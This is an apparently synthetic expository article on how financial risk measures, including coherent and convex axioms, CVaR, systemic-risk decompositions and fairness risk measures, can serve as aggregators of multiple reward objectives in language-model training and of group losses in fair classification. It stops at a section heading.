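# Risk measures applied across objectives instead of across outcomes

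## Two meanings of risk and the axioms behind them

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain quantity into a single number. Banks and their supervisors use such rules to decide how much capital a bank must hold against a portfolio of uncertain future value. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties a risk measure should have, and much of the present theory goes back to it. In that literature, risk is about outcomes. The portfolio may end the year up or down, each with some probability, and the risk measure condenses the whole range of possibilities.

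Some methods for training AI systems now use the same formulas for a different purpose. When a language model writes a response during training, several graders may score it on different objectives, such as accuracy and safety. The list of a response's scores on all m objectives, r = (r_1, ..., r_m), is its reward vector. Training needs a single number to maximize, so a function A(r), the aggregator, combines the scores into one. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses a formula from the risk literature for this step and takes the variance "across objectives, not across rollouts", where a rollout is one sampled response. Risk here means that a response does well on some objectives and badly on others, which can happen even when nothing about the response is uncertain.

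A model can have either kind of spread without the other. If it always gives the same accurate but unsafe answer, it carries no risk in the financial sense, because its scores are certain, but its accuracy and safety scores are far apart. If it instead chooses with equal probability between an answer worth 0.9 on every objective and one worth 0.5 on every objective, its scores are uncertain but don't differ across objectives.

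### What a plain average hides

Most studies that train a language model on several objectives reduce the rewards to one number, as *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) observes. The simplest way is to average them. Here are two responses, with scores from 0 to 1:

| | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Format | Safety | Mean | Variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
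| Even response | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Lopsided response | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

Training on the average gives neither response an advantage, because three surpluses of 0.2 fully offset a shortfall of 0.6 on safety. Montero and colleagues call this constraint neglect, and they find it both in GRPO, a common training method that adds up the raw rewards, and in GDPO, a variant that first puts the objectives on a common scale. A 7-billion-parameter model they trained with GDPO scored 43.1% on communication quality but only 12.3% on completeness in HealthBench, a test of medical answers. This imbalance is consistent with constraint neglect, though they concede that they have not linked it, response by response, to disagreement between the training rewards.

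Unequal weights change how large a gain in one objective must be to offset a loss in another, but they still allow the offset. With a weight of 0.4 on safety and 0.2 on each other objective, the lopsided response drops to 0.58 while the even one stays at 0.7. But a gain of 0.2 in helpfulness still offsets a loss of 0.1 in safety. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to weighted sums because they make safety interchangeable with helpfulness, so a high enough score elsewhere can make up for a severe violation.

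The same paper also points to a geometric limit of weighted sums. Suppose a model can give three answers, with helpfulness and safety of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). For any weights that sum to one, at least one of the two extreme answers scores 0.5 or more, while the balanced answer scores 0.4. No weighting therefore selects the balanced answer, but maximising the lower of helpfulness and safety does.

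Compensation can be appropriate. If the four scores were noisy readings of a single quality, averaging them would be sensible, and a penalty on their spread would mostly penalize noise. The case for a penalty rests on objectives like safety, where high scores on other objectives do not make up for a failure.

### Dispersion and risk

A dispersion measure, such as variance or standard deviation, describes how far the entries of a list lie from one another or from their mean. It is zero when all entries are equal, and adding the same amount to every entry leaves it unchanged. It is unsuitable as a training target on its own, because a response that scores 0.1 on every objective ties with one that scores 0.9 on every objective.

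A risk measure takes in the level along with the spread. Rockafellar (2007) keeps the two ideas apart in a tutorial, *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*: one can ask how uncertain a cost X is, or one can look for a number that stands in for the cost as a whole. A theorem in the tutorial pairs them. If D is a dispersion measure of the right kind and E is the expected value, then

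R(X) = E(X) + D(X) and D(X) = R(X − E(X)).

The right-hand equation subtracts the mean first, which removes any common shift, so the shift has no effect on D. Rockafellar writes for losses, where larger values are worse. For rewards, D is subtracted instead of added, and the aggregator becomes A(r) = mean(r) − D(r). With the unscaled variance as D, the even response keeps its 0.7 and the lopsided one falls to 0.58.

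Many measures could serve as D, and *Generalized deviations in risk analysis* (Rockafellar, Uryasev and Zabarankin, 2006) studies the general class. The class includes standard deviation and measures that treat entries above and below the mean differently, such as the semideviation, which counts only those below. Variance qualifies only under a looser definition, because it quadruples when every entry doubles. The choice of D matters because subtracting variance or standard deviation from the mean can lower a response's score even when the response has improved.

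### One list, two readings

Portfolio formulas work on reward vectors because a reward vector has the same mathematical form as a gamble. The lopsided response, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, corresponds to a gamble with those four payoffs, each equally likely. If each of the m objectives has weight 1/m and the weights are treated as probabilities, the expected value is the average score across objectives, the variance over outcomes is the variance across objectives, and the worst case is the lowest score.

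Almen and Dentcheva (2025) take this step explicitly in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, which studies systems made of many semi-independent units. They treat any set of non-negative weights that sum to one as a probability distribution on the numbers 1 to m, where m is the number of units. A list with one value per unit is then a random variable, and the space of these random variables is the space of lists of m numbers.

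So a theorem about risk measures on m outcomes is also a theorem about aggregators of m objectives. But the reasons for wanting the theorem's assumptions don't carry over as easily. Someone who holds the gamble receives only one payoff and has a three-quarters chance of avoiding the 0.1, whereas someone who reads the lopsided response gets all four scores at once, so the answer is certain to be unsafe. A probability of 1/4 is also a claim about the world that evidence can overturn, while a weight of 1/4 is a decision by the person who listed the objectives. Finally, a gamble's payoffs are all measured in the same unit, but accuracy and safety are not.

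Sometimes a real lottery connects the two meanings of risk. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, describes how a statistical model that minimises expected loss can err in one direction for male customers and in the other for female customers, and how replacing the expectation with another risk measure evens out the performance. The lottery is real here because a randomly chosen customer belongs to each group with a definite probability. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) cites economic research from 1980 onwards on how aversion to inequality between people relates to aversion to risk, including experiments that measured both in human subjects. For a single answer's objectives, one would have to invent the lottery, for instance by supposing that each user cares about exactly one objective and that the designer cannot know which.

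The formulas have been used in several fields before, and each field had its own grounds for accepting them. According to Föllmer and Knispel's survey *Convex Risk Measures*, they appeared in robust statistics and in insurance pricing, and economists arrived at them from the theory of preferences. More recently, *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) applies the axioms to social welfare and justifies them afresh, but concedes that one of them, positive homogeneity, may be too restrictive for allocating something among people.

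### The axioms and their financial reasons

In finance, *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) defines the risk ρ(X) of a position X as the money one must add to make the position acceptable to a supervising agency. Suppose a position will end up worth either +50 or −30, and the agency accepts only positions that cannot end below zero. The risk is then 30.

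Here X is a gain, and a smaller ρ(X) is better. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) reverses the sign and uses a risk-adjusted value, −ρ(X), for which larger is better. An aggregator is also a score for which larger is better. In the table, c is any constant, and "+ c" means adding c in every scenario or to every objective.

| Axiom | As a capital requirement | As a score for reward vectors r and s |
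|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X ≥ Y in every scenario, ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) | If r_j ≥ s_j for every j, A(r) ≥ A(s) |
| Translation invariance | ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) − c | A(r + c) = A(r) + c |
| Positive homogeneity (t ≥ 0) | ρ(tX) = tρ(X) | A(tr) = tA(r) |
| Subadditivity of the risk | ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) | A(r + s) ≥ A(r) + A(s) |
| Convexity of the risk (0 ≤ t ≤ 1) | ρ(tX + (1−t)Y) ≤ tρ(X) + (1−t)ρ(Y) | A(tr + (1−t)s) ≥ tA(r) + (1−t)A(s) |

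The first four rows are the 1999 axioms, and a risk measure that satisfies them is called coherent. *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) keeps monotonicity and translation invariance but replaces the other two axioms with the weaker condition in the last row. A measure that satisfies these three axioms is called convex.

Monotonicity has the simplest justification, since a position that pays at least as much as another in every outcome cannot need more capital. For objectives, the corresponding question is whether a response's score may ever fall when the response becomes more helpful and no less safe.

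Translation invariance comes from the idea of capital. With 10 in cash added, the position above will end at +60 or −20, so the agency requires 20, which is 10 less than before. The axiom works because cash is worth the same in every scenario and is in the same unit as the risk. To apply it to a response's objectives, we would need an equivalent of cash, so that adding 0.1 to helpfulness and 0.1 to safety meant adding the same thing to each.

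Convexity expresses the benefit of diversification. Suppose one position ends at +50 in one scenario and −30 in the other, and a second position does the reverse. Each needs 30 in capital on its own. An investor who puts half the money into each ends at +10 in both scenarios and needs no capital. In their short survey *Convex and coherent risk measures*, Föllmer and Schied (2008) justify convexity on the grounds that spreading resources over two strategies should not increase the risk.

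Value at Risk, the banks' standard measure, violates it. Value at Risk accepts a position if the probability of a loss stays under some limit, say 5%. Suppose two independent bets each lose money with probability 4% and otherwise break even. Each bet passes on its own, but a portfolio holding half of each loses money with probability 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, and fails. Föllmer and Weber use a general version of this example and also object that Value at Risk accepts very large losses as long as they are rare. These defects prompted the search for axioms. With objectives, it is unclear what a mixture is. An investor can buy half of two portfolios, but a model may have no answer whose scores lie halfway between those of a helpful, unsafe answer and a safe, useless one.

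Under positive homogeneity, doubling a position doubles its risk. This axiom has the weakest financial support. Föllmer and Schied dropped it because a very large position may be hard to sell, so its risk grows faster than its size. The axiom also implies that an acceptable position stays acceptable at any multiple, which Föllmer and Weber call "questionable from a financial point of view". *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) reports that the axiom was doubted from the start and cites evidence that people become more averse to risk when losses are large. For rewards, the question is whether multiplying every score by ten makes the gap between helpfulness and safety ten times as serious or only changes the units.

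Subadditivity lets a bank cap its total risk by giving each trading desk its own limit, because the risk of the whole bank can't exceed the sum of the limits. Subadditivity and convexity are equivalent under positive homogeneity, so someone who gives up homogeneity has to choose between them. Applying subadditivity to rewards raises the question of what it would mean to add the helpfulness and safety scores of two separate responses.

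Most risk measures in use are also law-invariant, a property not among the four axioms. This means that the capital requirement depends only on which values occur with which probabilities, whatever the scenarios behind them. The counterpart for objectives is symmetry, which means that the score depends only on which values occur, not on which objective has which value. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* defends the property as impartiality between people, because without it the welfare measure could favour particular recipients. It is much less clear whether a score of 0.1 on safety should lower the overall score exactly as much as a score of 0.1 on format.

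What do the axioms buy? In return for them one gets a complete description of the rules that remain. Föllmer and Schied proved it for functions on a finite set of scenarios, and a reward vector is such a function, so the result holds for aggregators word for word. Every coherent aggregator has the form

A(r) = the lowest value of w_1 r_1 + ... + w_m r_m over some set of weightings w,

where each weighting consists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. If the set contains only equal weights, A is the mean. If it contains every weighting, A is the minimum. Allow any weighting that gives no objective more than one half, and the lopsided response scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, while the even response keeps its 0.7.

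A convex risk measure allows more gradation by adding a penalty to the weighted average for each weighting before taking the lowest value. If the penalty is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far the weighting departs from equal weights, divided by a number k, then A is SoftMin, −(1/k) ln of the average of exp(−k r_j). In finance, the same formula with the sign reversed is called the entropic risk measure. At k = 2, SoftMin gives the lopsided response about 0.56.

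In finance, the weightings are different probability models, and a supervisor who distrusts any single model has good reason to use the one that gives the worst result. With objectives, the weightings are different views of how much helpfulness should count relative to safety. A designer who adopts a coherent aggregator therefore decides which views are admissible and trains each response under the admissible view where it scores lowest.

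## Banks in one financial system: components and outcomes together

A bank regulator faces spread across banks, because in any given future some lose money while others profit, and spread across futures, because nobody knows which one will come. *An Axiomatic Approach to Systemic Risk* (Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi, 2013) measures the risk of such a system over a table with firms along one side and scenarios along the other. The same table can describe a language model if objectives replace firms and the model's possible responses replace scenarios. Reducing the table to a single number requires deciding whether to combine across objectives or across responses first, and that decision can reverse the ranking of two models.

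Iyengar's lecture slides *Managing systemic risk* give an example with three firms and three equally likely scenarios. Positive entries are losses and negative entries are profits. The last two columns show the sum of all the entries in each row and the sum of only the losses.

| Scenario | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Sum | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −40 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| 2 | −40 | 50 | −40 | −30 | 50 |
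| 3 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 90 |

### Axioms for a table of losses

Let X be such a table, X_ω the list of all firms' losses in scenario ω, and ρ(X) the risk of the system. It helps to have a symbol for a system without uncertainty, so let Λ(x) be the risk of a system in which the firms' losses are x in every scenario. Chen and colleagues keep monotonicity and positive homogeneity from the axioms for a single portfolio, now applied to the whole table, and also require:

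- **Preference consistency:** if Λ(X_ω) ≥ Λ(Y_ω) in every scenario, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- **Outcome convexity:** ρ(tX + (1−t)Y) ≤ tρ(X) + (1−t)ρ(Y) for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.
- **Risk convexity:** if Λ(Z_ω) = tΛ(X_ω) + (1−t)Λ(Y_ω) in every scenario, then ρ(Z) ≤ tρ(X) + (1−t)ρ(Y).
- **Normalisation:** if every firm loses 1 in every scenario, the risk equals the number of firms.

The framework deliberately omits translation invariance so that it can include the price of deposit insurance, which pays out when firms make losses. If every firm profits in every scenario, the insurance costs nothing, and giving each firm an extra 10 cannot make it cheaper.

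This paper introduces preference consistency. Suppose a regulator prefers three certain losses of 30 to one certain loss of 90. Preference consistency then requires that replacing the single loss with the three smaller ones in one scenario not raise the risk of the system, whatever happens in the other scenarios. With only one firm, the condition follows from monotonicity.

The two convexity axioms describe different ways of reducing risk. Outcome convexity concerns pooling. The mixture of X and Y combines their money cell by cell, so a firm's gain in one can offset its loss in the other. Iyengar describes this as allowing cross-subsidisation. Risk convexity concerns removing a lottery. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the economy will be X or Y, and the scenario becomes known only afterwards. Z is an economy without the coin toss, whose risk level in each scenario is the average of the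 levels that X and Y would have there. Replacing the lottery with Z removes the randomness of the coin toss without moving money between X and Y, and the axiom requires that this not increase the risk.

The main theorem splits every such measure into two steps. If ρ can take any real value, it satisfies the axioms exactly when

ρ(X) = ρ_0(Λ(X_1), ..., Λ(X_n)),

where n is the number of scenarios, Λ is a monotone, positively homogeneous and convex function across firms, and ρ_0 is an ordinary coherent risk measure across scenarios. (If ρ is never negative, as with deposit insurance, the same split holds but ρ_0 need not be translation invariant.) Λ is the counterpart for losses of an aggregator.

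In the proof, if two tables have the same value of Λ in every scenario, preference consistency makes each at least as risky as the other, so their risks are equal. The risk therefore depends on the table only through its Λ values, and ρ_0 denotes that dependence. Outcome convexity makes Λ convex, and risk convexity makes ρ_0 convex. Chen and colleagues add that the split into Λ and ρ_0 still holds without convexity or positive homogeneity, as long as preference consistency stays. Someone who doubts that homogeneity makes sense for rewards can therefore still use the two steps.

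Ordinary training on a single reward number already has this form. The aggregator A(r) combines each response's scores into one number, and training maximises the expected value of A over the model's possible responses. Unevenness between objectives affects only the first step, and uncertainty about the response affects only the second. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 0.9 on every objective or 0.5 on every objective. A designer who wants to limit this risk can replace the expected value, 0.7, with the average over the worse half of the responses, 0.5, without changing A.

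### Why the regulator does not net gains against losses

The simplest choice for Λ is the sum of all profits and losses. Like several earlier measures of systemic risk, it treats the whole economy as one portfolio. In scenario 2 of the example, the sum is a profit of 30, although firm 2 has lost 50. That would be fine for an investor who owned all three firms. But the firms have different owners, so a regulator usually cannot transfer the profits of firms 1 and 3 to firm 2. Chen and colleagues therefore consider netting unsuitable for a regulator. If Λ counts only losses, its expected value over the three scenarios rises from 30 to 70.

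In a reward vector, netting corresponds to the plain average across objectives. Here, too, a surplus can't be transferred, because an answer's extra helpfulness can't make it safer. Someone can still judge that the extra helpfulness is worth the danger, and a designer who averages the scores has made that judgement in advance for every response.

Counting only losses is harder with objectives than with banks. Banks all measure their results in money, and zero naturally separates profit from loss. Safety and helpfulness have no common unit, and someone must first decide which scores on each objective count as losses.

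A measure can also reject netting without penalizing uneven losses. One that adds up losses treats a single loss of 90 and three losses of 30 alike, because the total is the same. Chen and colleagues therefore also offer CVaR taken across firms, which measures losses among the worst-off fraction of firms within a scenario. For three firms, with that fraction set to one third, it equals three times the largest loss, or 270 for the single loss of 90 and 90 for the three losses of 30. Applied to Iyengar's table, it gives 150 in every scenario, since the largest loss is always 50, so it no longer distinguishes scenario 3, where all three firms lose money, from scenario 2, where only one does.

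In another of their examples, uneven results cost an investor money. The investor holds two hedge funds, and each takes, say, 20% of its own profits as a fee. If both funds break even, the investor pays nothing. If one earns 100 and the other loses 100, the investor pays 20 to the successful fund, recovers nothing from the other, and ends up 20 down. But additional profit in either fund always helps, because the investor keeps at least 80% of it. So an aggregator can disfavour unevenness and still be monotone.

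### Measuring each component first

Almen and Dentcheva set out both orders for systems of many units and prefer the reverse one for their purposes. Each unit i first measures the risk of its own losses X_i over all scenarios, using a measure ρ_i. A second measure ρ_0 then combines the m results:

ρ_sys(X) = ρ_0(ρ_1(X_1), ..., ρ_m(X_m)).

One reason is privacy, since a unit can evaluate its own risk without sharing confidential data. Another is fairness between units. Their application is disaster relief, where a central authority distributes resources and each area manages its own response. For ρ_0 they suggest, among others, the average risk plus κ times the average amount by which the units' risks exceed it. If three equally weighted units have risks of 10, 10 and 40, the average risk is 20 and the excesses are 0, 0 and 20, which average 20/3. With κ = 0.6, the system's risk is 24. The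 extra 4 is a penalty for the third unit's much higher risk.

Their Proposition 1 establishes which properties the combined measure inherits:

| Property of ρ_sys | Sufficient condition |
|---|---|
| Convexity | ρ_1, ..., ρ_m are convex, and ρ_0 is convex and monotone |
| Monotonicity | All the measures, including ρ_0, are monotone |
| Translation invariance | All the measures, including ρ_0, are translation invariant |
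| Positive homogeneity | All the measures, including ρ_0, are positively homogeneous |
| Law invariance | ρ_1, ..., ρ_m are law-invariant |

The condition for convexity requires ρ_0 to be monotone, meaning that it must not rise when its entries fall. If the individual measures are convex, mixing two systems leaves each unit's risk no higher than the average of its risks in the two systems. Without monotonicity, ρ_0 could still assign the mixed system a higher risk than that average would give. "Mean plus variance" can rise when its entries fall, so the proposition does not cover it as a choice of ρ_0.

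This order also discards information. Each ρ_i uses the losses of one unit only, so the result cannot depend on which losses happen together. In Iyengar's table, all three firms have the same possible losses, 50, 20 and −40, each with probability one third. Applying the same law-invariant measure to each firm therefore gives equal risks, which leaves no unevenness for ρ_0 to penalise. The firms do differ under the other order, which adds up their results first and then takes CVaR over the worst third of scenarios. Only scenario 3 then counts, so Iyengar divides the risk among the firms in the proportion 20 : 20 : 50, with the largest share for firm 3, whose worst loss comes when the others are losing too.

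A regulator who fears simultaneous failures needs that information, but fairness can favour measuring each unit first. Suppose one area always bears a loss of 1 in the first system, while either of two areas is equally likely to bear it in the second. If Λ treats the areas alike, preference consistency makes the two systems equally risky, because exactly one area loses 1 in each scenario. The expected losses of the individual areas, however, are (1, 0) in the first system and (0.5, 0.5) in the second, and ρ_0 can rate the second as less risky because its losses are spread more equally. This is a serious consideration when people live in the areas, but it has no obvious counterpart for objectives, since "helpfulness" does not represent a person who could be treated unfairly.

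### A coin flip between two answers

A language model usually cannot blend two answers as an investor blends two positions, but it can choose between them at random. Suppose one answer scores (1, 0) on helpfulness and safety, another scores (0, 1), and the model's policy (its rule for choosing responses) is to flip a fair coin. The aggregator is the mean minus λ times the variance across objectives, and larger scores are again better.

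Scored on averages, the policy has an expected helpfulness of 0.5 and an expected safety of 0.5. The variance of (0.5, 0.5) is zero, so the score is 0.5 for every λ. Scored per response, each answer has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, and the policy therefore gets 0.5 − 0.25λ. A second policy always gives an answer worth (0.45, 0.45):

| Policy | Scored on averages | Scored per response | Per response at λ = 1 |
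|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.25λ | 0.25 |
| Always (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When each response is scored separately, the even policy wins if 0.45 > 0.5 − 0.25λ, or λ > 0.2. When average scores are used, the coin flip wins at any λ, although every answer it produces is either useless or unsafe. The two methods also disagree when the aggregator is the lowest score instead of a variance penalty. The coin flip then gets 0.5 on averages and 0 per response. SoftMin, which Montero and colleagues apply to each response separately, gives it 0.28 at k = 2.

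The counterpart of convexity for objectives is a concave aggregator, which scores an averaged vector at least as high as the average of the separate scores. If the aggregator is applied to a model's average results, the model gets credit for randomizing between two answers, as if the user received half of each. If it is applied to each response, that credit disappears, because a coin flip between two answers gets exactly the average of their scores. Concavity then means that a single answer worth (0.5, 0.5), if the model can write one, scores at least as high as a coin flip between answers worth (1, 0) and (0, 1).

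Scoring each response separately, with λ above 0.2, may favor a balanced response when it should not. If the user has made a dangerous request, (1, 0) may stand for full compliance and (0, 1) for a refusal. Partial compliance worth (0.45, 0.45) then beats the refusal. The objection here is to treating safety and helpfulness as interchangeable, and scoring on averages would not remove it.

For "mean minus λ variance", the score on averages exceeds the expected score per response by λ times the expected variance, across objectives, of r − E(r), the response's departure from the policy's average scores. For the coin flip, r − E(r) is (0.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 0.5), so the gap is 0.25λ. If the model instead flips between (1, 1) and (0, 0), both objectives depart from their averages by the same amount, and both orders give 0.5. The gap therefore arises when the scores on different objectives depart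 from their averages by different amounts, especially when one rises as the other falls.

In both coin-flip policies, each objective scores 1 or 0 with equal probability, so a law-invariant risk measure applied to each objective separately cannot distinguish them, even if it is more cautious than the expected value. A rule must evaluate both objectives together on each response to distinguish a model that is sometimes good on both from one that never is.

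Scoring on averages also violates preference consistency. With λ above 0.2, an answer worth (0.45, 0.45) scores higher than either (1, 0) or (0, 1) but lower than a coin flip between them. Almen and Dentcheva's measure can produce the same pattern, for instance when it takes the expected value of each component and then the worst case across components, so in general it lies outside the class that Chen and colleagues describe.

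### When averaging over responses is appropriate

Researchers in reinforcement learning with several objectives know the same choice under other names. Let R be the return vector, the total reward on each objective over one episode, and u a function that turns it into a single utility. The two criteria are:

- **Scalarised expected returns (SER):** u(E[R]), which averages first.
- **Expected scalarised returns (ESR):** E[u(R)], which scores each episode first.

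*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) contains an example similar to the coin flip. One action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability, another always leads to (1, 1), and the utility is the product of the two rewards. Leaving aside a discount factor that doesn't affect the comparison, the gamble is worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 under SER and the safe action is worth 1. Under ESR, the gamble is worth 0 because one reward is always zero, and the safe action is still worth 1.

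The survey recommends SER if the same user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate. It recommends ESR if the policy runs only a few times or each episode serves a different person, as in medicine, where a patient has one course of treatment and gains nothing from a good average over other patients. *Multi-objective multi-agent decision making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) shows that repetition alone does not determine which criterion to use. Of two people who commute daily, one who has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time on three days out of four can judge by monthly averages, while one who must never be late has to judge every trip.

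SER and ESR are identical when the objectives are combined in a sum with fixed weights. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation*, extend the comparison from expected values to other risk measures and find that combining a minimum across objectives with a worst case over outcomes also gives the same result in either order. For the coin flip, both orders give 0. In general, they advise averaging first for aggregate performance over many runs and scoring first for consistent performance on each run.

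By these criteria, most objectives for a chatbot's answers call for scoring per response, because the answers go to different people, and someone who gets an unsafe answer doesn't benefit from the safe ones others got. Averages suit quantities that add up for someone, such as computing costs, which the operator pays as a monthly total. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* finds that most studies reduce the objectives to one number. They do this at the level of individual rewards, so they already combine the objectives for each response before averaging across responses, though with a fixed weighted sum either order gives the same result.

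Safety constraints have often limited the average cost across responses instead of the cost of each one. *Safe RLHF* (2023) replaces the requirement that every response be harmless, which it describes as too hard to guarantee, with a limit on expected harm. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". If a response is safe whenever its cost is at most zero, costs of −1 and 0.8 average to −0.1, so the policy meets the limit even though its second response is unsafe. This is netting across responses instead of across objectives. The paper's experiments started from models that already met the limit on average. Further training on the average constraint did not make them safer, and they still often produced unsafe responses. Training on a constraint for each prompt and response reduced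 the number of unsafe ones.

Scoring each episode causes a problem for the many reinforcement learning methods that rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a policy into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a non-linear utility of the total reward cannot be split this way. The problem doesn't arise if graders score only a finished response, because there is then a single reward vector and nothing to split.

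For an agent that earns rewards at many steps, *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) treats applying the utility at every step as a third criterion. Suppose an agent spends one step on work worth (1, 0) and the next on a safety check worth (0, 1). If the variance penalty is applied at each step, the total is 1 − 0.5λ. If it is applied to the whole episode, which is worth (1, 1), the score is 1. The per-step penalty would discourage a sensible division of labour, so the aggregator should score the finished job if that is all the user receives.

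## Losses of different groups: units, weights and duplicates

A classifier that predicts whether people will repay a loan may make more mistakes for some groups than for others. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) applies financial risk measures to the list of each demographic group's average loss. Unlike objectives, groups have losses measured in the same unit, and their relative sizes give real probabilities.

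### Seven axioms for group losses

Draw a person at random and record the average loss of that person's group. This gives a random variable L, whose mean is the ordinary average loss over the population. Williamson and Menon call a classifier perfectly fair if L is constant, and they train it to minimise

R(L) = E(L) + λD(L),

where D measures deviation. For two equally large groups and the standard deviation, R is the average loss plus λ/2 times the gap between the groups. They require seven properties of R and give a reason for each:

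| Axiom | Reason |
|---|---|
| Convexity | Otherwise splitting people into subgroups could lower the measured risk |
| Positive homogeneity | Multiplying the loss function by a constant should not change which classifier is best |
| Monotonicity | The overall risk should not rise when every group's loss falls |
| Lower semicontinuity | A technical condition that avoids problems with limits |
| Translation invariance | Adding a constant to the loss function does not change the unfairness |
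| Aversity: R(L) > E(L) unless L is constant | Any departure from perfect fairness should cost something |
| Law invariance | It should not matter which group has which loss |

Convexity and monotonicity together also keep training tractable, because they make the training problem convex when the loss function is convex. Williamson and Menon consider positive homogeneity desirable but not essential, and argue that dropping any of the other properties causes problems.

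They conclude that mean plus standard deviation is not a fairness risk measure because it violates convexity, though they don't rule out using it. That reason is mistaken, because the standard deviation is convex by the triangle inequality. The measure can, however, violate monotonicity. Suppose 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another, and both groups have a loss of 0.2, so R is 0.2 at λ = 1. If the small group's loss falls to zero, the mean drops to 0.18, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.06, and R worsens to 0.24. A small enough λ prevents this.

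### Averaging the worst-off groups

CVaR, the average over the worst fraction of cases, satisfies all seven axioms. Let 1 − α be the fraction of the population to average over. Williamson and Menon use a known formula for it:

CVaR_α(L) = the lowest value, over all thresholds q, of q + E[max(L − q, 0)] / (1 − α).

It works because raising q slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second by that amount times the share of people whose losses exceed q, divided by 1 − α. The two changes cancel when exactly 1 − α of the population has losses above q. The second term is then the average excess over q among these worst-off people, and adding q gives their average loss.

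Take four equally large groups with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and let α = 0.5. At q = 0.3, only the last group exceeds the threshold, so the expected excess is 0.3/4 = 0.075, and the formula gives 0.3 + 0.075/0.5 = 0.45. This is the average of the two highest losses. A second classifier with a loss of 0.35 on every group does worse on the mean (0.35 against 0.3) but better on CVaR (0.35 against 0.45). At α = 0.6, the worst 40% consists of the last group and six tenths of the one before it, and CVaR is 0.4875. At α = 0.75, only the last group counts. (The paper's shortcut for whole numbers of groups averages the nα highest losses out of n. That appears to be a slip for n(1 − α), since it would average three groups here instead of one.)

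Training minimises the formula over the classifier and q together. For any fixed q, groups with losses below q drop out, and training focuses on the rest. As α approaches 0, the objective becomes the average loss, which the paper links to John Harsanyi's impartial observer. As α approaches 1, it becomes the highest group loss, in line with John Rawls's maximin principle. The final version cites an experiment in which a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's best fitted people's views of distributive justice.

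The final version of *Fairness risk measures* reports small experiments on a synthetic dataset with one binary sensitive feature and on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict high income and the groups are men and women. Williamson and Menon trained linear classifiers with α from 0.1 to 0.9 on 100 random splits of the data. As α rose, the gap between the two groups' losses shrank and their average loss grew. On a single split, they also compared the method with a standard support vector machine (SVM) and with fair-ERM, an earlier method that constrains unfairness during training, and found relatively favourable trade-offs for suitable α. The paper plots these results but does not tabulate them. The results support the claim that α controls the trade-off, but a comparison on one split is weak evidence that CVaR beats the alternatives.

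### People who belong to several groups

A classifier can be fair by sex and fair by race and still be unfair to combinations of the two. Suppose four groups are equally large, and the error rate is 0 for white men and black women but 0.4 for white women and black men. Men, women, white people and black people then all have an error rate of 0.2.

In *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, Dentcheva and Tian (2026) handle the overlap by treating each combination of attributes as a separate group. Two sexes and five race categories make ten groups, and each person belongs to exactly one. They then combine losses in three stages: within each group and true class, across groups within a class, and across classes. The middle stage uses the same penalty as Almen and Dentcheva's disaster-relief example, κ times the average excess over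 the mean risk, with κ between 0 and 1. Dentcheva and Tian prove that the three-stage construction is coherent.

The classifiers were trained on survey data from California to predict who has public health insurance, and tested on eight states, including California. The true positive rate is the share of people with public insurance whom a classifier correctly identifies. The table gives the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's, so 1 means equality. The last column gives results for a method that constrains the groups' true positive rates to be equal during training.

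| Groups | Plain SVM | Dentcheva and Tian | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (2) | 0.951 | 0.967 | 0.951 |
| Race (5) | 0.747 | 0.819 | 0.737 |
| Sex and race (10) | 0.565 | 0.665 | 0.530 |

The advantage grows with the number of groups. Dentcheva and Tian suspect that the constraint overfits because some of the ten groups contain very few positive examples. Their method's overall F1 score, a measure of classification quality, was almost the same as the SVM's, but it was lower in Texas, Florida and Georgia. On the Adult data with three race groups, the ratio rose from 0.743 to 0.876, and was still 0.874 after they corrupted the recorded race of 20% of the training examples.

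Their own tests complicate the explanation. On the Adult data, raising κ in the middle stage from 0 to 1 lifted the ratio for race from 0.764 to 0.839. On the insurance data, raising κ had almost no effect, and the improvement came with the coefficient of the outer stage, which penalises differences between the insured and uninsured classes rather than between groups.

### When the entries have different units

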